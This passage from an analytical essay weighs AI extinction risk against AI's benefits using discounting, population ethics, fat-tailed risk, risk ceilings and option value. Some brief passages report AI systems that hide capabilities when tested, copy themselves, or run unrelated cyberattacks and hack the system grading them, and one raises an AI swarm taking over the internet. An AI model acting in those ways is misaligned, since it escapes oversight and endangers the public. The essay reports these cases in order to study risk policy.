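In Jones's one-time gamble, people who discount the future more heavily should be more willing to gamble on AI if it only makes people richer. With a γ of 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption was 1/7 × 1/2, or about 7%. The 1/2 is the combined discount rate of 2% divided by the sum of that rate and the 2% growth rate. If the combined rate were 5%, this fraction would be 5/7 and the cutoff would rise to about 10%. If the combined rate were 0.1%, the cutoff would be about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the rate does.

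The cutoff falls because AI's advantage shrinks as ordinary growth catches up, while extinction takes away every later year in full.

The effect reverses when AI also lowers the death rate. Halving that rate raises the cutoff to about 91% when Jones discounts very little, compared with 30% at his usual discount rate, because every future generation shares the benefit. Jones finds almost the same result with a γ of 3, where the low-discount cutoff is 0.9% without the fall in mortality and 91% with it.

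This can happen even if AI cuts the death rate by much less than half. With a γ of 2, if AI cuts the death rate by about 3%, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 8.6% at both his usual discount rate and his lower one. If AI cuts the death rate by 10%, the cutoff is 12% at the usual discount rate and 21% at the lower one. So anyone who expects even modest medical progress from AI, and no comparable progress without it, can't assume that in this model concern for the future favours caution.

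But Jones compares accepting AI now with rejecting it forever. If the risk is 50% today and 20 years of safety research would cut it to 6%, then in his low-discount case waiting would lose about a tenth of the value of success but nearly double the chance of achieving it. A patient planner who would accept a 91% risk rather than never have AI should still wait in this case. His result is therefore a strong argument against giving up AI permanently but a weak one against delaying it.

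Discounting can also favor either an earlier or a later launch in Bostrom's timing model, which counts only people alive today. The table shows the model's best launch dates when the initial risk is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Life no better after launch | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
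| 5% | 12.4 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

If superintelligence only lengthens life, most people would not benefit until they would otherwise have died, perhaps decades after the launch, but the danger comes at the launch itself. An impatient person therefore discounts the benefit more than the danger and wants a later launch. If superintelligence also makes life much better, the benefit starts straight away, and an impatient person wants it sooner.

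In the notation of Bostrom's formula, discounting hastens the launch when life afterwards is more than 1 + (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/*r* times as good as before. This threshold is 1.23 times as good if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about 3.4 times if research cuts it by 1% a year. The discount rate's effect on the case for speed therefore depends on what someone expects AI to do and when.

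Supporters of rapid development have to apply the same discount rate to AI's benefits as to its risks. A 3% rate gives distant generations almost no weight, but it also reduces the value of the 1,400-year lives that make Bostrom's gamble look attractive.

### What extinction costs if future people count

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater. The survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and the Earth would remain habitable for perhaps another billion years, whereas civilisation has lasted only a few thousand.

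With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill another 80 million. Parfit thought the difference between these two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Someone who counts only those deaths will find this absurd. But about 130 million babies are born each year, and if that continued for a million years, extinction would prevent 130 trillion lives, more than 16,000 times the number of people alive now.

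A discount rate can give nearly all future lives almost no weight. At 3%, all future births together count for about 4.3 billion present lives, so including future generations would raise the cost of extinction by only about half. At 0.1%, they count for 130 billion, and the people alive today become a small part of the total. The impersonal view therefore changes the decision about AI dramatically only if the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is very low.

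In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should take priority over developing technology quickly. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, each year of delay wastes the energy of countless stars. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

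If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of risk means an expected loss of ten million years, the same as a delay of ten million years. If humanity had only 10,000 years left, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to a century, which is still far longer than any pause that campaigners have proposed.

Binder's model gives a more practical version of this argument. Society should wait as long as research raises the chance of a safe launch proportionally faster than other existential dangers reduce the chance of surviving to launch. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, a safe launch would end them, and research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. Society should then launch when the risk from AI reaches about 0.9%. If that risk starts at 50%, this would take 38 years.

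For people alive today, Bostrom's corresponding answer is a wait of 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. The formula is nearly the same as the one for humanity as a whole, but it uses the rate at which people alive today die, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year, instead of the much smaller yearly chance that everyone dies from something other than AI. Much of the disagreement about whether to hurry is about which of these two death rates should count.

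### Whether people who might never exist should count

Defenders of person-affecting views reject Parfit's answer because nobody suffers by never being born. Few people think that a couple who choose not to have children have wronged the children they might have had. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one defender pointed out that these views are not selfish, since they can require great sacrifices for others. On this account, it isn't obvious that an altruist should want to create new happy people while existing people are suffering.

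The most serious difficulty for person-affecting views is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste in cheap containers that will leak in 300 years and poison thousands of people. Its energy policy also affects where people work and whom they meet, so after 300 years the people who live near the site would not have existed under a different policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to object to the cheap containers, although almost everyone would think the government had done something wrong.

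A critic on LessWrong suggested applying Bostrom's reasoning to earlier generations. Bostrom's gamble, a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years, would have raised the life expectancy of people in 1850. But if they had taken it, nearly everyone alive today would probably never have existed. That seems to be at least some reason against the gamble.

Most people are not committed to either a strict person-affecting view or a fully impersonal one. Someone could give possible future people a thousandth of the weight of people alive today and still care a great deal about extinction. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at the current birth rate, even that small weight would make the loss of future people 16 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. (Extinction would be terrible without counting them, and one of the strongest arguments for spending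 on AI safety ignores future people entirely.)

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection. He accepts that future people count but denies that there are likely to be so many of them. People who worry about existential risk often think it is high, and if it stays high, humanity will not last long. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% in every century and each century that humanity survives is equally valuable. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from the present century would raise that to five. If the risk were 1% in every century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100, so the gain would still be worth only one century of human life.

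Thorstad's argument greatly weakens Bostrom's claim that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. If the risk stays at 20% a century, that reduction is worth about five years of delay. For it to be worth ten million, the future would have to last about a billion years on average. The yearly chance of extinction would then have to fall to around one in a billion, which would be extraordinarily low for a species that has had nuclear weapons for only 81 years.

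The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in each later one. Making this century safe would then be worth 200 centuries, instead of the one it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad thinks people who rely on this reply have given too little evidence that the risk will fall so far and stay low.

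Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could make the future safer by helping to prevent wars and defend against new biological weapons. This gives people who take the impersonal view a reason to want it eventually, but it also makes a failed launch worse. If successful AI would protect humanity for millions of years, launching it before it is safe puts those years at risk. It is therefore inconsistent for supporters of rapid development to promise a secure future while relying on Thorstad's picture of a short future to play down the loss from extinction.

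Nobody knows whether the risk will fall that far. If we average over the possibilities, a 1% chance of a billion-year future adds ten million years to the average, which outweighs everything likely to happen in the next few thousand years. One percentage point of safety would therefore still be worth a delay of about 100,000 years, even to someone who is 99% sure that Thorstad is right.

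## Small probabilities of total loss and limits on acceptable risk

Expected value sets no limit on how much an unlikely outcome can count, so a 1% chance of a billion-year future can outweigh everything else. Even a tiny chance of a large enough loss from AI can likewise settle the decision. Many economists and philosophers doubt that anyone should decide this way.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he does not conclude from this alone that releasing the model would be wrong, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

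Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might approve the release. At $10 million each, 8,000 deaths cost $80 billion, and Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024. A 1% risk would be much harder to justify, because its expected cost is $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output.

An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses, and premiums from the houses that don't burn down pay for those that do. A gamble with everyone's life can't be averaged this way, because if it were lost, nobody would be left to benefit from later gambles. The usual case for expected utility therefore rests on consistency. Anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few basic conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. But Millner (2013) points out in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that those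 conditions don't determine how bad extinction is.

Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe doesn't make the risk small. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should use the average, 5.05%, which is about fifty times the lower figure. But many people can't say how likely each figure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Someone who can say only that the risk lies between 0.1% and 10% can't tell whether it exceeds Jones's cutoff of 4.9%.

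### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the method can break down altogether. The paper is mainly about global warming, but its short list of comparable catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems".

Weitzman argued that because human civilisation has never gone through 10°C of warming, scientists have to judge the chance of disaster from milder events. They also have to allow for the possibility that outcomes vary far more than their sample suggests. He showed that this allowance produces a "fat tail", which means that the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes shrink only slowly. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

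The loss grows quickly as consumption falls. In the utility function that most economists use, it has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero if γ is at least 1. With a γ of 2, each halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to half of today's level, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. Each disaster is half as likely as the one before but about twice as bad, so each adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the last, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite.

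Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. In his version, the tail is so fat that the calculation breaks down whenever people are at all averse to risk, because the amount that people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of future consumption becomes infinite.

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited cases. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) tested one of these conditions using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates imply that each further halving of output was between a fifth and a twentieth as likely as the last. At a middle value of an eighth, the expected loss is infinite only if γ is at least 4, which is higher than most estimates. These data are useful evidence about wars and depressions but little evidence about extinction,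 because people survived every disaster in the sample.

Nordhaus's objection to the utility function matters more for AI. Suppose society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of an impact is one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which no sensible society would do. Nordhaus therefore suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as people put a finite price on a small risk to their own lives.

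The theorem fails if the loss has a limit. If extinction is a loss of *L* and nothing is worse, a 1% risk of extinction adds 1% of *L* to the expected loss, and the expected loss from all possible disasters together can't exceed *L*.

In the unlimited version, the possibility of extinction can make the expected loss infinite even without a fat tail. Millner notes that any chance of zero consumption is enough when γ is 1 or more. But refusing AI would then have an infinite expected loss too, because an asteroid or a war could still kill everyone. Comparing expected losses then couldn't show which choice is better, so treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help opponents of AI.

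Weitzman had anticipated the proposal to limit the loss and included a limit in his own model. He worried that the infinity would simply become a very large number that depended on a limit nobody knew how to set. In one example, humanity faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, γ is 2, and survival is worth 1,000 times each person's consumption. Under his formula, people should then give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If survival is worth only 100 times their consumption, which is roughly the ordinary value of a statistical life by Weitzman's reckoning, the figure falls to 33%.

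Millner is more optimistic about limits, citing a proof by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky that, when utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which policy is better. But the threshold varies from case to case, and in Jones's models a 1% chance of extinction is easily large enough to reverse a decision. Millner also warns that a society's valuation of catastrophe could depend heavily on its most risk-averse members, even if they are very few. Weitzman was right that whether AI is acceptable depends on a value for human survival that nobody knows how to measure, but his dismal theorem does not show that AI is unacceptable.

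### When tiny probabilities decide everything

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs every earthly loss. Even a small chance of a finite reward can outweigh nearly any earthly loss if the reward is large enough.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with about a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by a thousandth, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working,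 and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory implies that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something vast enough. A timid theory implies that a slight extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, no matter how much there is to gain. The third kind of theory violates the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises for losses. Setting a limit on how bad extinction can be avoids recklessness but leads to timidity, because once losses are near the limit, a loss a thousand times larger counts as hardly any worse.

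Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, as the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The threshold is hard to set. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 and the mathematician Condorcet 1 in 144,768, according to a *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen. Monton leaves it partly to individual judgement.

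The result can also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose AI could cause extinction in a thousand ways, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The total risk is about 1%, but someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each way separately would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which groups outcomes by how good or bad they are and ignores an extreme group only if its combined probability is below the threshold. A 1% chance of extinction would then count under either Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's.

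Most published estimates of AI risk are too high for these puzzles to matter much. A risk of 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and people routinely and reasonably guard against much smaller dangers. They wear seatbelts, for example, although the chance of dying on a ten-mile drive in the United States is roughly one in ten million. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it's hard to find a principle that dismisses the main projects for protecting the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

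An arbitrary threat can also usually be matched by an opposite one that is just as arbitrary. In the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" answer, modelled on the objection to Pascal that a different god might punish people for believing in his. A one-in-a-quadrillion story about AI destroying the world would face the same objection, because someone could invent an equally likely story in which refusing AI destroys it. The objection doesn't work against a 5% estimate supported by an argument, unless there is a comparable argument that refusing AI carries a similar risk.

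Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* considers a more modest version of the case for ignoring small probabilities. It separates low objective chances, such as lottery odds, from low estimates that mostly reflect ignorance about how the world works, and considers rounding only those estimates down to zero. Many estimates about AI do reflect such ignorance. But a rule that rounded 1% or 5% down to zero would also exclude many of AI's hoped-for benefits, including a small chance of 1,400-year lives.

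Small probabilities do matter for more limited choices. Kosonen thinks that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold and just above Condorcet's. Someone could reasonably hesitate to act on so small a probability and still take the overall risk seriously.

### Precaution, worst cases and fixed ceilings

Some decision rules give catastrophe special treatment instead of averaging it with other outcomes. All of them have to account for the risks of refusing AI, because AI might prevent other disasters and less careful countries might build it anyway.

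The precautionary principle has stronger and weaker forms. In the form governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of the danger before acting. It doesn't settle how much precaution to take, because deciding which measures are cost-effective requires another cost-benefit analysis.

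The strongest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that acting and not acting both carry risks, so anyone who followed this rule consistently could do neither. That seems right for AI, because nobody can show that a future without it would be safe either. Weitzman similarly asked whether the precautionary principle implied by his own work would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

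Häggström makes the narrower demand that developers show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that its risk is small. Much of Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to this rule, because it would allow AI that carries some risk. The rule might still amount to a ban for now, because Häggström doubts that today's safety tests can provide the evidence. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognises a test could hide its capabilities.

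Another approach, called maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Someone who always followed this rule would never cross a road, because the worst case is being killed. But Sunstein accepts it in special circumstances, when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, one option's worst case is far worse than the others', and avoiding that option does not require giving up too much.

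AI meets these conditions only in part. The probability estimates are poor, as Carpenter and colleagues argue. But refusing AI could mean giving up great medical benefits, and the worst case without AI is also extinction, through war or disease. Maximin then produces a tie. The natural way to break it is to ask which extinction is more likely, but that requires the probabilities that maximin was meant to do without.

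A fixed ceiling sets the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. This simplifies the decision, because enthusiasts can't justify exceeding the ceiling by promising larger gains. But it can increase the overall risk if it applies only to AI. Suppose the ceiling is 1%, and AI carries a 2% risk of extinction but would remove a 5% risk from other causes. Humanity's chance of survival would be 98% with AI and 95% without it, so enforcing the ceiling permanently would make extinction more likely.

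A ceiling on AI risk looks better if it only delays AI. If the other dangers are spread over fifty years, and five years of research would halve the risk from AI, then waiting would lower the total risk to about 1.5%. A ceiling on the combined risk from all causes would work in both cases, but it would require an estimate of how much danger AI would remove, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that estimate.

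### Ceilings in other fields

Dangerous industries have worked under risk limits for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Hubinger's estimate for AI comes to about 1% a year, a hundred times the upper limit. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% by 2100 implies an average annual risk about four times the limit. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% averages 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit but still about fifty times the level the British regulator calls broadly acceptable.

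Regulators also set limits on the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. The same British agency considers the risk of an industrial accident that could kill 50 people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A stricter Dutch guideline allows a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least ten people and 1 in 10 million for those that kill at least a hundred, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

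Extended to eight billion deaths, the Dutch guideline would limit the acceptable risk to about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year. Almost any large project might exceed that, so a rule for chemical plants clearly doesn't work at that scale. Supporters of AI can add that no chemical plant could cure most diseases. Even so, a society that won't accept a 0.02% yearly chance of losing 50 people needs a very good reason to accept a higher chance of losing everyone.

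A ceiling's usefulness also depends on how accurately the risk is calculated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Worldwide, the cores of at least five commercial reactors have partly or wholly melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, a rate of about 1 in 4,000. American rules did not cover most of those reactors, so this is not a direct test of the target. Nuclear engineers can at least measure how often pumps and valves fail, whereas AI developers have no equivalent data on loss of control.

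Extinction was a practical question for scientists on the Manhattan Project, who had to consider whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues found this very unlikely, but concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental evidence made further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company called the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and then asked for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because the first nuclear test took place in July 1945, a year before they called for further work.

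Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, according to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the number in Häggström's example. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, denied that there had ever been a real chance of disaster. But Compton's reasoning is still relevant, because he considered the danger of stopping and thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

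The physicist Adrian Kent criticised a similar reassurance in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). One group of physicists had calculated that the Brookhaven collider had at most a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and presented this as comforting. With six billion people alive, that limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be no more than about one in ten billion a year to be consistent with ordinary radiation rules, even without counting future generations.

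The physicists' figure was an upper limit, and they had good theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower. AI developers have no such theory, and the published estimates of AI risk are best guesses, not upper limits. Any very low estimate is also hard to trust. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a safety argument may itself be wrong. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, it can't by itself establish that a risk is one in a billion.

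### Aaronson's 2% and repeated releases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a much higher ceiling for AI. He calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%, according to Häggström. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson argues that many other things threaten humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the risk.

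His argument addresses the danger of refusing AI, but its strength depends on how large the other dangers are. In Binder's example, they carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, which adds up to 2% in about twenty years. At that rate, building AI with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe would be better for humanity's survival than going without it for more than twenty years, provided the AI removed every other danger. It would be worse than a five-year delay that cut the risk from AI to 1%.

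Häggström doesn't give a number for his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a number like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini.

If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. After ten releases, the total risk of extinction is 18%. After 35, it is

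1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 51%

To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks of different releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every model built with current methods is deadly and a 98% chance that none is. The first release would show which is true, so the total risk would stay at 2% no matter how many followed. In reality, the risks are probably partly correlated. A safe release is some evidence that similar models are safe, but weaker evidence about a much more capable one, and companies release new models because they are more capable.

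Aaronson's figure, as Häggström describes it, covers AI development as a whole, so it does not imply that a 2% risk is acceptable for each release. To stay within it, a company would have to count the risks from its competitors' models and all future models toward the same 2%.

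## Irreversible outcomes and the value of waiting

A company close to its limit on total risk can stop releasing stronger models and start again later, but an extinction caused by a release can't be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices in which only one option can be reversed, such as whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore. They found that people who expect to learn more about such a project should be more reluctant to start it, even if they don't mind taking risks. Starting now gives up option value, the benefit of being able to decide after learning more, and that loss counts against the project.

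### When waiting is worthwhile

Suppose a project has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000. Starting now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than not starting at all. Now suppose that a year of testing would show whether the project is safe, but the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. People would then go ahead and gain 90 if the project was safe, or cancel it and lose nothing if it wasn't. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, almost twice that of starting now.

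If they learned nothing during the year, they would face the same risk for a smaller benefit. The expected value of waiting would then be 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5, which is less than that of starting at once.

The test doesn't have to be very good. If it never raised a false alarm but caught only one dangerous project in five, waiting would be worth 45.5, still slightly more than starting now. But if people could stop the project at the first sign of trouble and lose only 20, starting now would be worth 94, and waiting would be a mistake. The case for delaying AI therefore depends on how much people would learn in the meantime, and on whether they could stop the harm once they saw it.

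### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, doing more harm than good in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

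If every sector adopted the technology immediately and a disaster followed, many would be unable to give it up. With slower adoption, the sectors that hadn't yet adopted it could avoid it. Each year without a disaster is also some evidence that there won't be one. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the initial chance of the technology being disastrous is 20% and that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the 20% to 8.4%, and forty would lower it to 3.3%.

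A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output each year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the damage from being stuck with the technology. The sectors with the least to lose therefore adopt first, and adoption speeds up as the danger falls.

The model's most surprising result is that faster-improving technologies should often spread more slowly. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

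This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. For example, an AI that writes more persuasively can also write more persuasive propaganda. At their discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 (1/0.014) if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 (1/0.002) if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them.

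The 60-year figure is fragile because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, adoption of the faster technology should begin after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it soon becomes much better than the old technology. But after 40 years the faster technology should be in only 30% of sectors, compared with 78% for the slower one. The result also requires large damages, as the version they published in 2024 makes clear.

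People lose little from an early delay in this example because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Many people already find AI more useful than what it replaced, so they would lose more from a delay.

The model is also a poor fit for extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, which a sector can limit by not using AI. Avoiding AI would not protect a hospital if an AI developed elsewhere killed everyone. Applying their reasoning to extinction would mean limiting how quickly AI becomes more capable, not just how many businesses use it.

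### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans questions this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He argues that if people discover harms by using AI, they may need to adopt it sooner.

Suppose AI could be used in two periods, and in each it brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful. If people learned nothing from the first period, using AI would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%. But if full use in the first period would reveal whether AI is safe, and people could then stop, using it would be worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. At 40%, the average loss of 0.6 in the first period would be offset by a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second.

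If they can't stop, they should be more careful. With a 20% chance of harm, they should start at about two-thirds of full scale, whereas they should use AI fully if they could reverse the decision. With a 27% chance, they should still start at a little under half of full scale, although AI would be a bad bet if they couldn't learn from it. (Two formulas in Gans's 2024 manuscript contain algebra mistakes, so these figures come directly from the gains and losses in his model.)

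Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms without releasing AI. If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to change how much AI people use in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, people who would otherwise have adopted AI should wait for the results. He thinks lab researchers are good at finding direct harms but may miss those that appear only when many people change their behaviour. For instance, they could find out whether a chatbot gives students wrong answers, but not what happens to schools when every student has one.

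Gans is mostly concerned with harms like job losses and misinformation. People can't learn from a harm that drives them extinct, but they can learn from less capable systems while mistakes are still survivable. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

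The incident supports both sides. Developers learned about a danger because the agents were running, as Gans would expect. But they could have kept studying those agents without building more capable ones, so the need to learn from use is a weak argument for advancing the frontier quickly.

Small trials are a compromise between waiting and full release. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) prefers small-scale experiments to a pause in AI development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, called a sandbox. After the test, the regulator would either allow a public release or withdraw the system. This seems sensible for most harms, but for the most dangerous systems it would work only if the sandbox could contain them.

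### Speed limits and Amodei's case for pacing

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

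A company that cares too little about harm to the public would go right up to the cap. If it had private reasons to worry, it could go more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale the technology back, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping at a safer level. They prove that no rule gives the public a better worst-case result than this adaptive speed limit, whatever the company privately knows and however much it favours its own gains within the broad range they consider. When there are finitely many possible levels of technology, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to replace later.

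The proof supports having a speed limit but doesn't establish what the limit should be. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far the company has scaled up and enforce the cap. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) likewise recommends regularly updated rules as the default for new technologies, but adds that regulators should identify extreme risks in advance and plan for them. This planning matters for AI because the evidence that would justify a lower cap might come too late.

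Amodei has also proposed a speed limit. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI was like using bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models can do both, and he considers them extremely valuable for safety research. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

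Amodei's argument rests on option value, the benefit of delaying a decision until more is known. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have taught people nothing, whereas a pause now would give researchers time for informative tests. He has a point about what researchers can study, but a pause in 2023 could still have been useful. It could have given governments time to write rules and set up independent testing, and it would have postponed the dangerous systems that he now worries about.

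Lifland's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He estimates that applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

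Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, but even the longer delay is less than half the year Amodei hopes for. Amodei has also called for outside evaluators and coordination between companies and governments, and a regulator could extend the waiting period. Unless those measures slowed AI much further, his proposals would not delay it for as long as his own argument requires.

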